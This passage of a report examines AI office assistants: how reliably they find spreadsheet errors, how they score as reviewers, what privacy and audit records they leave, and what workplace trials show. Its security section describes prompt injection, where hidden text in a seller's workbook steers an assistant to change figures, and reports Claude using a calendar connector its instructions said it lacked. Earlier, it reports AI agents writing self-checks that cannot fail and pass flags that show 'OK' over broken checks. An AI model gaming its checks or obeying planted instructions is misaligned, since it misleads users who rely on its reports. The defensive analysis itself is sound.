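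Those errors were planted, whereas Aurigemma and Panko ran Excel's checker and a product called Spreadsheet Professional on their 97 natural errors. The tools usefully flagged an error in 5 of 970 opportunities, or about 0.5%, even though the students who ran them already knew where the errors were and had been told to give the software the benefit of the doubt. Most of the errors were planning errors, and a rule that looks for inconsistent formulas won't detect a misunderstanding that is repeated in every formula.

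In a study of 50 working spreadsheets, by contrast, Powell, Baker and Lawson reported that automated tools accounted for about 80% of the errors that inspectors found. Nobody knows how many errors the inspectors missed, though. They spent little more than three hours on each workbook and initially didn't speak to the people who had built it, so they could easily have missed planning errors. They also used a feature that maps a workbook's structure, which Aurigemma and Panko left out of their test.

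Poeltl and colleagues found that many of the checks AI agents add to their own work are superficial. In one MBABench-2.0 workbook, GPT-6 Astra set each forecast to the average of the past five years, then tested whether the forecast lay between the lowest and highest of those years. An average always does, so the test could never fail, even if the company had just lost its largest customer.

Another common fault was in the summary cell that tells the user whether all the checks have passed. Grok 4.6 wrote:

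`=IF(COUNTIF(D7:D30,"FAIL")=0,"OK","FAIL")`

The formula counts the cells that contain the word "FAIL" and shows "OK" if there are none. But if a check breaks and returns #VALUE!, that cell doesn't contain "FAIL" either, so the summary still shows "OK". Poeltl and colleagues found flags that could show "OK" over broken checks in dozens of workbooks by several agents. If every row in the range holds a check, it is safer to count the passes:

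`=IF(COUNTIF(D7:D30,"OK")=ROWS(D7:D30),"OK","FAIL")`

If a check returns an error, the count of passes is then one short and the flag changes to "FAIL". This fixes the flag, but it doesn't fix a check that can never fail. A quick way to test the flag or a check is to enter an absurd number in a copy of the workbook and see whether anything turns red.

### AI models as reviewers

The debugging tasks in SpreadsheetBench 2 are close to what an office reviewer does. The model has to find and repair errors planted in a workbook without being told what or where they are. The workbooks average 21 sheets. Claude Opus 4.6 did best but fully repaired only 12% of them. DeepSeek-V3.2 repaired 10%, GPT-5.2 8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 7%.

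Measured by cells, Claude Opus 4.6 got 50% of those that needed changing right, and GPT-5.2 got 39%. These figures are not detection rates like Panko's 60%, because the model also has to make the correct repair, and one fault can affect many cells. The results varied widely between types of error:

| Planted error | Cells put right by Claude Opus 4.6 | Cells put right by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sign | 86.6% | 20.3% |
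| Reference that shifts, or fails to shift, when copied | 56.5% | 32.4% |
| Double counting | 40.3% | 56.6% |
| Embedded hardcoded values | 39.5% | 31.3% |
| Visible error codes such as #REF! | 18.4% | 22.3% |

To repair a visible error code such as #REF!, the model has to work out what the formula used to refer to, perhaps on another sheet. This helps explain the low scores on these errors, which are surprising because a program can locate every #REF! in a workbook instantly. Hardcoded values are a bigger worry for users because they show no error code, and the best model corrected fewer than half of the affected cells.

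Claude Opus 4.6 spent more than 60% of its steps on these tasks inspecting the workbook, so lack of effort doesn't explain the failures. Newer models would probably score higher, but this benchmark has no published debugging scores for them.

AI models look much better as reviewers when they grade benchmarks. Poeltl and colleagues had human experts grade 12 workbooks made by AI agents and compared the results with those of their AI judge, which runs on GPT-5.6 Sol. The experts and the judge agreed on 96.4% of 1,152 verdicts. The judge missed 11.1% of the violations the experts found, or about 25 of roughly 220, and raised about 17 false alarms.

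A miss rate of 11% would be excellent for a human inspector, but the judge's task is easier. It works through the benchmark's fixed list of criteria, and the house standards settle questions of style in advance. A separate program compares the final answers with an answer key, so the judge doesn't decide whether they are right.

An office reviewer has no such list or key. In the rent-review task from GDP.xlsx, where a model listed six of nine tenancies, the judge had a rubric listing the tenancies that belonged in the answer. Garre and colleagues also instructed their judge not to complete the task itself. A manager would have to search the workbook to learn that three were missing, which is the work the assistant was supposed to save.

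Even with its rubric, the MBABench-2.0 judge missed violations about three times as often in real attempts as in examples where experts had planted them by hand, where it missed 3.4%. Anderson's tools had also done far better on planted errors than Aurigemma and Panko's did on natural ones. Vendors who test a review feature on planted errors will probably overstate how well it works.

Models don't always favour their own work. The GPT-based judge scored GPT-6 Astra 11.3 points above Claude Fable 5.1. When Poeltl and colleagues made Fable 5.1 the judge, it scored its own workbooks 11.6 points below Astra's. A detailed rubric leaves little room for favouritism, so this result may not apply to a model that is only asked whether its own workbook looks right.

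### One company's model reviewing another's

Microsoft already uses one company's model to review another's work in Critique, a feature of Copilot's report-writing tool, Researcher. According to Microsoft, GPT drafts the report, then Claude improves its structure and completeness and checks that key statements have clear citations. Critique is the default wherever an administrator has allowed Anthropic's models. Microsoft doesn't describe it as reviewing edits in Excel or Word.

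In a related feature, Model Council, GPT and Claude separately write full reports on the same question, and Copilot adds what Microsoft's *Auto Critique and Model Council features in Researcher (Frontier program)* calls a "cover letter" on where they agree and disagree. Council is available only to customers in the Frontier programme. It lets a careful reader see the disagreements, whereas with Critique, Claude improves the draft before the user receives it.

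There is little public evidence on how many errors Critique catches. When Critique launched in March 2026, TestingCatalog (2026) reported that it had scored 13.88% higher on the DRACO benchmark than Perplexity's research tool, which was running Claude Opus 4.6. That compares two whole products, so the gain could come from better searching or from GPT's draft. To show that using a rival's model makes a difference, Microsoft would need to compare the same drafts without review, with Claude's review and with a review by GPT.

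The best evidence that a second model might catch errors the first one misses comes from a test on scientific papers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and asked AI systems to review them. GPT-5.5 caught the most, with 71, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 60 and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 42. Running the same model three times uncovered nothing new, but pooling the findings from all the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models raised the total to 91. Adding two commercial review services brought it to 93.

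The models still missed the same errors more often than they would have by chance. If those three models had missed errors independently, together they would have caught about 93 of the 100 (1 − 0.29 × 0.40 × 0.58), but all the models from the three companies combined caught only 91. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged the omission.

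Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which matter in an office. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments to catch its 71 errors, or about 51 comments per paper. Many may have been fair criticisms of the original papers, but someone has to read them all. An AI model did the scoring, with only some checks by hand, so small differences between systems mean little.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) also found partial overlap between reviews. Two reviews by the same model shared 52% of their findings, while reviews by different models shared between 37% and 46%. Changing models therefore helped, but less than one might expect from separate companies' products.

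Models also tend to make the same mistakes when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. Two models that both answered wrongly would have picked the same wrong option a third of the time by chance. According to *When Does a Second Model Help?*, they did so about 60% of the time. More accurate models shared errors more often, so the problem may not go away as models improve.

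This makes disagreement more informative than agreement. If GPT and Claude give different figures for the same deal, at least one is wrong and the user knows where to look. A matching figure is more likely to be right, but both models may have misread the instructions in the same way. The second model should also be given the original request and source documents, because with only the finished workbook it can check whether the formulas are consistent but not whether they answer the question.

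### Which checks suit which stakes

A full inspection costs too much for most files. Aurigemma and Panko put commercial inspections at about 50 hours per person for a team of three to five. Four narrower checks cost less or find things that reading the cells won't:

| Check | How to do it | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculation | Change an input and see whether the results respond | Hardcoded values, broken links | Wrong assumptions, missing items |
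| Comparison of versions | Compare the formulas before and after an edit | Stray edits, overwritten formulas | Changes that should have happened but didn't |
| Reconciliation to source | Match inputs, totals and item counts to the original records | Omissions, miscopied figures | Wrong calculations based on the right figures |
| Independent rebuild | Build the model again without looking at the first version | Misread instructions, wrong methods | Misunderstandings that both builders share |

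Recalculation takes a minute and is worth doing on any workbook that someone will use again. It would let a user catch the hardcoded value in the five-cell workbook. Panko warns in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) that people tend to choose test values that confirm what they expect, so one of the values should be extreme. A bigger difficulty is that the tester often has no independent way of knowing the right result, which Panko calls the oracle problem. Recalculation can show that a figure changes when it should, but in a large model it can't show that the figure is correct.

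Version comparison avoids much of that problem, because the old file is the standard for everything that shouldn't have changed. It suits small edits to an established workbook, such as a budget that a department updates every month. The comparison has to cover formulas as well as values, because a hardcoded value can match the correct result. After the discount rate changes in the five-cell workbook, the comparison should show a new entry in B1 and no altered formulas.

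Files that leave the company, or that are used to decide who gets paid, also need to be reconciled with the source records. This is the best way to catch omissions, which both people and AI models are poor at noticing. The reviewer should start from the original records and tick off each item in the workbook, because starting from the workbook would only confirm the items already there. For a long list, comparing the number of items and the total with the source is a quick first step.

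An independent rebuild takes the most work of the four, so it suits decisions that are hard to reverse, such as how much to pay for an acquisition. It also comes closest to solving the oracle problem. Aurigemma and Panko say that building another spreadsheet may be the only way to know what a complex one should show. The rebuild doesn't have to reproduce every sheet, since a simpler model of the main cash flows may be enough to show that a valuation is off by 20%.

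A second AI agent can rebuild the work in less time than a person needs to read the first version. But two AI versions can agree and both be wrong. On the ten-year forecasting task in MBABench-2.0, seven agents misread one question in the same way and gave the same wrong answer. Poeltl and colleagues ran each model in no more than four harnesses, so at least two models must have made that mistake. For a decision of this size, one of the two builders should be a person who can ask the client what an ambiguous instruction means.

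## Security analyses and records of what the assistants do

The people in those experiments were looking for honest mistakes. An outsider can also cause an error deliberately by planting text in a file that the assistant will read, a technique called prompt injection. Suppose the firm in the five-cell example gets its workbook from the company selling the payment. The seller benefits if the firm uses a discount rate of 8% instead of 10%, because the deal then shows a gain. Text hidden in the workbook might get the assistant to change the rate.

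An assistant that can both read outside files and edit can turn a stranger's text into an edit or a message, using the user's permissions. The seller doesn't need a password, because the user has already signed in and opened the file. If the assistant could only read the seller's file, it might give a misleading answer, but someone at the firm would still have to act on it. An assistant that edits but never reads anything from outside will make mistakes, but the seller can't steer them.

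Anthropic warns that in its own tests it found ways to make Claude for Word change contract terms or financial figures, or reveal private information through a web search. Claude for Outlook waits for the user to click send on emails and calendar invitations, but that check doesn't cover other routes, such as web searches.

Anthropic's main advice, to use the add-ins only with trusted files, is hard to follow. In its guide to Claude for Word, Anthropic warns that files from the other side of a deal may contain hidden instructions, but it also advertises Claude's ability to summarise the other side's changes. A law firm that wants this feature has to accept some risk, but it can limit the damage by turning off "Let Claude work across files", so that a conversation about the other side's contract can't also change the firm's own workbook.

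### How often attacks succeed

Anthropic publishes detailed figures on prompt injection, but the best-known ones are for its browser agent, which reads and acts on web pages. VentureBeat took the figures for Claude Opus 4.8 from the model's system card, the document of test results that Anthropic released with it in May 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the figures for Opus 4.8's successor.

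| Test | Model | Attacks that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser agent, safeguards off | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.7% of attempts | VentureBeat |
| Browser agent, safeguards off | Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% of attempts | VentureBeat |
| Browser agent, safeguards on | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% of attempts | VentureBeat |
| Browser agent, 129 scenarios | Claude Opus 5 | 0% | The Decoder |
| General test by the security firm Gray Swan | Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% after 15 attempts | The Decoder |
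| General test by the security firm Gray Swan | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% after 15 attempts | The Decoder |

The zero for Opus 5 is a very good result, but it doesn't rule out successful attacks. If attacks succeeded in 2.3% of scenarios like these, a run of 129 failures would still happen about one time in twenty. Real attackers can also keep trying until something works and then use it on many companies, rather than choosing attacks at random.

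Opus 4.8 was the same model in both browser tests, so the safeguards around it account for the drop from 31.5% to 0.5%. Applying Anthropic's figures to Copilot is therefore risky, even when Copilot is running Claude, because Microsoft supplies the harness. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft's defences include stricter standing instructions, a technique called "spotlighting" that separates untrusted text from the rest of the prompt, and a detection service called Prompt Shields. None of these descriptions includes a success rate for attacks on Copilot in Word or Excel.

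There was less evidence in the spring of 2026 on OpenAI's models, which Copilot also runs. VentureBeat found that the system card for GPT-5.5 covered prompt injection only through connectors, which link a model to outside services, and only with attacks OpenAI already knew about. OpenAI had acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

### EchoLeak

In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot that let an outsider make it send out a company's private data without the user clicking on anything. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft rated the flaw "critical". Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, gives it a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 in its record *CVE-2025-32711* (2025).

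Microsoft had fixed the flaw by the time it became public, and customers didn't need to install anything. According to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025), there was no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack. EchoLeak shows that such an attack was possible against a widely used product, but not that customers lost data. In May 2026, Microsoft published an advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), on another flaw that could expose data through Copilot.

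### What the Claude add-ins send to Anthropic

File contents also leave the user's computer when there is no attacker. The traffic that Pluto Security analysed in June 2026 included the full text of Word documents whatever the prompt, but Excel and PowerPoint content only when needed. Someone who asks Claude an unrelated question while a 60-page customer contract is open in Word therefore sends the whole contract with the question. Pluto saw no preview of what would be sent and no notice afterwards.

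The difference between the programs probably affects prompt injection too. Any text planted in the body of a Word document reaches the model with the first prompt, while text planted in an Excel cell reaches the model only if it reads that part of the workbook.

Anthropic told Pluto that the add-ins were working as designed. Pluto accepts this, and objects only that ordinary office workers won't expect it. Pluto sells security services to companies that adopt AI tools, including these add-ins, so it benefits if readers worry about them. But anyone can easily check its main finding by watching the same traffic with standard developer tools. Anthropic also states in its current guide that the add-in sends Anthropic the content Claude reads from the document.

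Pluto's other main finding concerns connectors, which can link a Claude account to services such as Slack, Gmail and Google Calendar. In Excel and PowerPoint, Claude was told in its standing instructions that it couldn't send messages or contact outside services, but each request also listed the account's connectors among the available tools. When Pluto's testers asked for a calendar invitation in PowerPoint, Claude first offered to make a slide about it, then used the calendar after one follow-up question.

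Anthropic replied that the instructions were product guidance and not a security control. An administrator therefore can't rely on Claude's own account of what it can do, and should check which connectors are switched on. A connector set up for another purpose may let the add-in send information out of the company.

Anthropic regards all this as intended behaviour, so it has no fix to announce, and there is no severity score to compare with EchoLeak's. Counting each company's published flaws is therefore a poor way to judge which product is safer.

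Pluto also questioned how long Anthropic keeps the data. The guides to the add-ins give a limit of 30 days, with some exceptions. But Anthropic's consumer privacy policy of August 2025 allows the company to keep data for five years and train models on it if a Pro or Max subscriber has left "Help improve Claude" switched on. Pluto found nothing to show which rule applied to the add-ins. Subscribers who work on confidential files can avoid the five-year rule by switching that setting off.

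### Blocking files by sensitivity label

Companies can use sensitivity labels to keep some files away from both assistants. A label is a tag, such as "Confidential", that stays with a file or email. Companies manage labels in Microsoft Purview, a set of tools for protecting data and keeping records.

On Anthropic's Enterprise plan, a company can choose which labels to block. Anthropic says Claude for Excel then won't work with a workbook that has a blocked label, or upload an attachment that has one. It also won't work with a workbook if it can't read the label. This is safer than allowing access, since the worst result is that someone can't use Claude on a harmless file. The feature is still in beta for Word.

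Microsoft offers several ways to restrict Copilot's use of sensitive files. If a label encrypts a file and lets a user view it but not extract its content, Microsoft says the user can't use Copilot while that file is open. A data loss prevention (DLP) policy can also block Copilot from processing items with certain labels, though Copilot can still mention that such a file exists and link to it. According to Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026), the company planned to extend this block, starting in mid-April, to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files in all storage locations, including users' own computers.

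A third option is a label setting that stops Office from sending a file's content to Copilot and similar services. Microsoft's *Use sensitivity labels to block all connected experiences that analyze content* describes a change that extended this setting from some such Microsoft services to all of them. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends Sensitivity Label Block for Connected Services* (2026) notes that the ordinary settings page for labels doesn't show the setting and that administrators can configure it only with PowerShell commands.

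Label-based blocking can't protect a file that nobody has labelled. Copilot reduces this problem slightly by copying the label from a source file to a new document. Microsoft lists Word, PowerPoint and Outlook as supporting this, but not Excel. A company that has Copilot build a workbook from a confidential memo should therefore check whether the workbook has a label.

### The fault with confidential emails

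In early 2026, a coding error let Copilot Chat use emails labelled confidential in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, even when companies had set up DLP policies to prevent this. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), customers first reported the fault on 21 January, and Microsoft's advisory is dated 3 February. A fix was reaching customers by 10 February, and Microsoft expected to finish rolling it out by 24 February.

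Microsoft said in its defence that nobody gained access to information "they weren't already authorized to see", as quoted in eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*. The fault was much less serious than EchoLeak, because Copilot showed people only emails from their own folders. But Microsoft's defence doesn't answer the complaint that Copilot processed material the companies had set up the policy to keep out of it altogether.

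The fault also shows why a company should test its settings. After the fix arrived, Office 365 for IT Pros sent a message labelled confidential about an invented project, then asked Copilot about the project. Copilot's reply mentioned an internal reference but withheld the content. The test takes a few minutes, and the site remarks that Microsoft could easily have checked Sent Items before release. An administrator could repeat the test in several folders, and again after major updates.

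### What administrators can find out afterwards

If the colleague who finds the typed 110,000 in B3 asks the IT department how it got there, the answer depends on which assistant made the edit and which settings the company had turned on a month earlier.

| Record | What it contains | Covers edits in Office? | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Enterprise audit log | Events such as sign-ins, new chats and uploads, without the text of chats | No | Exports cover 180 days |
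| Claude Compliance API | Prompts, replies, tool calls and the text that tools return | Yes, once switched on | 6 years by default |
| Claude's OpenTelemetry export | Prompts, tool inputs and outputs, and references to documents | Yes, once set up | The customer decides |
| Purview audit log | User, time, program, files that Copilot read or changed, and AI model | Yes | 180 days by default |
| Purview eDiscovery | Prompts and replies | Yes | Depends on the company's retention policy |

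Pluto reported in June that the Claude add-ins appeared in neither the Enterprise audit log nor the Compliance API, which lets a company's software retrieve records from Anthropic. Pluto based this on explicit statements in Anthropic's help pages at the time. Anthropic now says that the Compliance API includes sessions from all four add-ins, but the Enterprise audit log still does not.

Claude's work in office software is missing from the audit log, but the log would have recorded little detail about it anyway. The log lists events and, according to Anthropic, leaves out even the titles of chats. It could have shown that someone started a conversation, but not that Claude replaced a formula with a number. The Compliance API is more useful here because it returns the conversation itself.

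Pluto also wrote that neither side recorded the add-ins' traffic. That was true of the vendors' own logs, but Anthropic said on a help page from the same month that Enterprise customers could send the add-ins' activity to their own monitoring software through OpenTelemetry, a common format for such records. The customer has to run the software that receives the records, and Anthropic says they normally omit the text of Claude's replies.

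If the Compliance API is switched on, the IT department has a good chance of finding out how 110,000 got into cell B3. According to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, each transcript includes the tool calls, so it should show the instruction that entered the number. The search may be tedious because the list of sessions can't be filtered by user. Tool inputs are cut off after 10,000 bytes unless the administrator asks for more. The transcript shows what Claude was asked and what it returned, but not what happened on the computer, so it won't show whether the user later changed the cell by hand.

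Many companies will have no transcript. The Compliance API is for Enterprise customers, not people on the Pro, Max or Team plans. Anthropic's *Access the Compliance API* adds that only the organisation's Primary Owner can turn it on. The API doesn't list sessions that ended before recording began, so a company that turns it on after discovering a problem can't use it to retrieve those earlier sessions.

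Copilot keeps its basic records automatically if the company has auditing turned on. For the edit to B3, the Purview audit log should show who was using Copilot, when, and that Copilot modified the workbook. Microsoft's list of fields also includes the label on each file, whether a policy blocked access, and whether Microsoft detected a prompt injection. Another field names the AI model, so an administrator may be able to tell which model was used even if the user chose the Auto setting.

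One Microsoft page says the audit log captures prompts and replies, but Microsoft's training material says it doesn't. The log's list of fields supports the training material, because it includes an identifier for each message but not the text. The messages are in the user's mailbox, where an administrator can find them with eDiscovery, Purview's tool for legal searches.

Neither record has a documented field for the cells that Copilot changed. The IT department could read the request and establish that Copilot edited the workbook, but it would probably have to compare saved versions of the file to see what happened to cell B3. Claude's transcripts are more informative on this point, but Copilot's records are more likely to exist.

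Companies that use both assistants can combine the two sets of records. *Extending Purview Into Enterprise Claude and Enterprise ChatGPT*, a blog post by the practitioner calebamcdowell, explains that Purview can import Claude's records through the Compliance API. The post calls this link "a camera, not a lock" because it shows what happened but doesn't block anything. By contrast, Purview can apply DLP rules to Copilot while someone is using it.

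Detailed records also create a security problem. The Compliance API doesn't hide passwords or personal data in transcripts, and deleting a conversation in the add-in doesn't delete its transcript. Transcripts from Claude for Word probably contain full copies of contracts and memos. A company that turns on the Compliance API to monitor its confidential files may therefore store copies of them for six years, unless it sets a shorter period. Organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law lack these records, because the Compliance API leaves out their add-in sessions.

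## Workplace trials, surveys and reported failures

An audit log can show that Copilot changed a workbook, but researchers have to study people at work to find out whether the change saved time or whether a colleague had to repair it later. In a randomised trial with more than 7,000 workers, Copilot cut the time people spent on email. The researchers couldn't assess the quality of the work, though, and the Copilot study that graded people's work observed only 11 people.

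### A randomised trial at 66 companies

People who choose to use an AI assistant may already work differently from colleagues who don't, so comparing the two groups can mislead. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, avoided this problem by having companies give out Copilot licences at random. The trial covered 7,137 workers at 66 large companies between September 2023 and October 2024. Half of them received Copilot and could use it as much or as little as they liked. The researchers asked the companies to keep the groups unchanged for six months, and used activity logs from Outlook, Teams and Word to see how each group's habits changed:

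| Measure | Average before | Effect of getting a licence | Estimated effect of regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, per week | 11.7 hours | −1.3 hours | −3.6 hours |
| Teams meetings, per week | 5.2 hours | No significant change | No significant change |
| Work in Word, per week | 1.6 hours | No significant change | No significant change |
| Start to finish, document with one contributor | 158 hours | No significant change | No significant change |
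| Start to finish, shared document | 288 hours | −42 hours | −73 hours |

The last column applies to people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. Many licence holders used it less; the average was 41% of weeks, and company averages ranged from 6% to 75%. To estimate the effect of regular use, Dillon and colleagues assumed that only people whom the licence had turned into regular users saved time. The two email figures imply that this group was about 36% of workers (1.29 ÷ 3.56). If occasional users also saved time, the 3.6-hour estimate is too high. The 1.3-hour estimate doesn't depend on this assumption.

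The way the logs count email time may also inflate the saving. Gaps of less than 15 minutes count as part of the same session, so four two-minute emails count as about half an hour if read ten minutes apart, but as eight minutes if read one after another. Copilot users did group their email into fewer sessions, which may account for some of the measured saving. The grouping had its own benefit, though, because regular users gained about four hours a week in email-free blocks of at least 30 minutes.

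People used Copilot most in Teams, yet they spent as long in meetings as before. Dillon and colleagues suggest that workers can change how they handle an inbox on their own but need everyone's agreement to shorten meetings. The typical participant was unlikely to get that agreement, since only about 12% of their close colleagues had Copilot. Workers with more Copilot users among their close colleagues showed no clear difference, but even in that group the average share was only 37%, so the explanation remains untested.

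Regular Copilot users finished shared documents about three days sooner, a 25% reduction. That time runs from a document's creation to its completion, so it includes days when nobody worked on it. Copilot may have helped co-authors catch up with each other's edits, but they may also have reviewed the text less carefully. The researchers never saw the documents' content, so they couldn't tell. They left out Excel and PowerPoint because they considered early generative AI better suited to the tasks people do in Outlook, Teams and Word.

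*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) has four authors, three of whom work for Microsoft, and Microsoft's marketing team recruited the companies. Random assignment makes it hard to bias the comparison, however, and the paper reports several results that don't help Microsoft sell Copilot. A more practical limit is that most of the workers could also use tools such as ChatGPT, according to the paper, so the trial measures what Copilot added to the tools they already had. The trial also ended almost a year before Microsoft released the Excel agent.

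### The 26 minutes a day

The most striking figure for Copilot comes from a much larger but weaker study. The UK Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reported that civil servants saved an average of 26 minutes a day, which would add up to 13 working days a year. In the trial, 20,000 people in 12 organisations had access to Copilot during the last three months of 2024.

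The 26 minutes is an average of users' own estimates. Near the end of the trial, 7,115 users chose from ranges that ran from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The Government Digital Service took the middle of each range and counted the top one as 60 minutes. It relied on estimates because savings spread over a whole day's work are hard to measure, and a survey was a practical way to reach so many people. But respondents had to imagine how long the work would have taken without Copilot. The Government Digital Service also doesn't mention subtracting time spent on checking in its published method.

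The survey also seems to have missed many of the people who found little use for Copilot. Only 2% of respondents said they hadn't used it, but about 20% of licence holders were inactive in a typical month, according to the usage logs. On the deliberately pessimistic assumption that everyone who didn't respond saved nothing, the average across all 20,000 people would be about nine minutes (26 × 7,115 ÷ 20,000). If the respondents estimated their own savings well, the true average is probably between nine and 26 minutes.

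Very little of this evidence concerns spreadsheets or slides. Monthly use of Copilot peaked at 71% of licence holders in Teams, compared with 23% in Excel and 24% in PowerPoint. A finance worker in one focus group said Copilot produced first summaries efficiently but struggled with complex data.

Two evaluations published in 2026 cover earlier trials of Copilot. For *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial*, the Department for Work and Pensions (2026) surveyed 1,716 Copilot users and a comparison group, which makes it easier to separate Copilot's effect from other changes. That trial ended in March 2025. *Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (2026) examines how useful Copilot seemed to employees of a large research organisation, 550 of whom received licences in May 2024. Neither trial tested Claude, which wasn't available in Copilot until September 2025.

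### What happened when someone marked the work

The UK's Department for Business and Trade had 1,000 of the licences in the cross-government trial and ran its own evaluation alongside it, reported in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). For a week, 300 staff kept diaries in which they recorded 1,424 tasks, how long each took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. Most of the 300 had volunteered for the pilot.

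The department then corrected the diary figures in a way the cross-government survey had not. If someone spent half an hour making slides with Copilot and didn't use them, the department counted half an hour lost. It did the same for tasks that people took on only because they had Copilot. The correction reduced the time saved per task from 1.5 hours to 1.3 for drafting, from 2 hours to 0.6 for data analysis, and from 0.8 hours to zero for presentations. The correction is a little severe, because an extra task may be worth doing, but it shows how much a reported saving depends on whether anyone uses the result.

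The department also watched 11 people do short tasks in early 2025. Three people with Copilot and three without analysed an invented dataset in Excel and presented the results on a slide for senior staff. Another three with Copilot and two without compared two reports and wrote an email about them. An analyst then marked the work from 1 to 5 without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Accuracy, with Copilot | Accuracy, without | Quality, with Copilot | Quality, without | Time, with Copilot | Time, without |
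|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excel analysis | 1.5 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 25:01 | 20:33 |
| PowerPoint slide | 1.5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 10:47 | 18:30 |
| Summary of reports | 4 | 2.5 | 4 | 3 | 12:37 | 41:34 |
| Email | 4.3 | 4 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 7:30 | 7:43 |

Copilot users summarised reports faster and more accurately than the other group, but were slower and less accurate in Excel. They finished their slides almost eight minutes sooner, but scored 1.5 for accuracy, while the other group scored a perfect 5. The slides result is the most instructive, because a survey about time saved would have made Copilot look successful.

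These results are weak evidence because, with three people in a group, one poor Excel user could account for most of the gap. Three whole-number marks can't average 1.5, so either the marker gave half marks or some averages cover only two people. The department says to treat the results with caution.

It is less cautious in concluding that the observed tasks and the diaries show similar trends, and that self-reporting therefore introduced little bias. This is fair for summaries and emails, but not for Excel, where the diaries showed time savings but the observed users took longer. At least 74% of the diary entries on data analysis also recorded satisfaction with Copilot, but a user who doesn't notice a wrong total can still be satisfied.

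The department found no robust evidence that the saved time made people more productive, though it collected little data on this. Colleagues without Copilot hadn't noticed any improvement. Some users said they spent the time on more strategic work, and others said they went for a walk at lunch.

### Who checks the output and who repairs it

People also recorded in their diaries how long they spent checking Copilot's work compared with their own. They reported spending less time in 51% of the entries for emails and more time in 30% of those for slides. In 15% of the data analysis entries, people either hadn't checked the output or felt the comparison made no sense. The published figures combine those two answers, so it's unclear how much analysis went unchecked.

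In interviews, most users said they regularly checked Copilot's output, but some admitted to being less thorough when they weren't going to share it. That is sensible for a private note but riskier for a workbook, because a colleague may inherit the file later and assume that someone has checked it. Among the diary keepers, 22% said they had noticed false information from Copilot and 43% said they had not, though the 43% includes anyone who received false information and believed it.

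Other surveys come mainly through press coverage, and their findings seem to conflict. Cawley's *Workers are spending more time correcting AI-generated content than doing actual work* (2026) appeared on the technology site TechRadar. Ten days later, Cawley's *'This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem'* (2026) reported that barely any workers verify what AI tells them. Both could be true if some people pass on unchecked work and others repair it. *ה-AI חסך לכם זמן?* (2026), from the Israeli news site Walla, describes an international study that fits this explanation, in which about 66% of workers had spent extra time checking colleagues' poor AI output. That figure is a share of workers, so it doesn't measure how much time the checking took.

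Checking and correcting the AI's work also takes up users' time. Hale (2026), in *Workers are spending hours every week 'botsitting'*, reported that people get work out faster but then have to go back and correct it. Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at Georgia Tech, explains that this is tiring because there is no obvious point at which to stop. People usually know when something they are writing is finished, but when they check an AI's work, they don't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what it would look like. Copilot did reduce email time in the randomised trial, so Wilkins (2026), in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*, goes too far in taking Feigh's argument to mean that AI is more trouble than it's worth. However, Dillon and colleagues didn't measure whether the emails created extra work for the people who received them.

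In Workiva's *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (2026), 84% of executives were at least somewhat confident in AI output that no person had reviewed. Yet 26% said that internal audits had found AI errors in material that had already reached the board or people outside the company. Workiva sells software for company reporting, so it benefits from concern about mistakes in it. The 26% is the share of executives who know of such an error. It doesn't measure how many documents were wrong, and a company whose auditors never look for AI errors would have none to report. FM magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny* reports from the same research that 47% of investors actively search company disclosures for AI mistakes.

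### Failures that became public

The Australian government paid Deloitte Australia A$440,000 (about US$290,000) for a 237-page report on the country's welfare system, published in July 2025. The report cited academic papers that don't exist and quoted a passage that doesn't appear in the federal court judgment it named. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, told Newsday (2025) that he had raised the alarm.

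Deloitte replaced the report with a version containing a correction note dated 26 September (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to Fortune (2025), Deloitte disclosed in the new version that it had used Azure OpenAI, a Microsoft cloud service that lets companies run OpenAI's models in their own software. The disclosure therefore does not indicate that Deloitte used Copilot or Claude.

Human experts had reviewed the final document, according to the trade site SightsIn Plus. If so, they can't have looked up every reference, the one check that would have exposed the problem. The department that commissioned the report also published it without noticing the problem. Deloitte agreed to a partial refund, as Paoli reported in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (2025), and SightsIn Plus says this was the last instalment of the fee. The government bore the rest of the cost and had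 to rely on an academic outside the project to find the errors.

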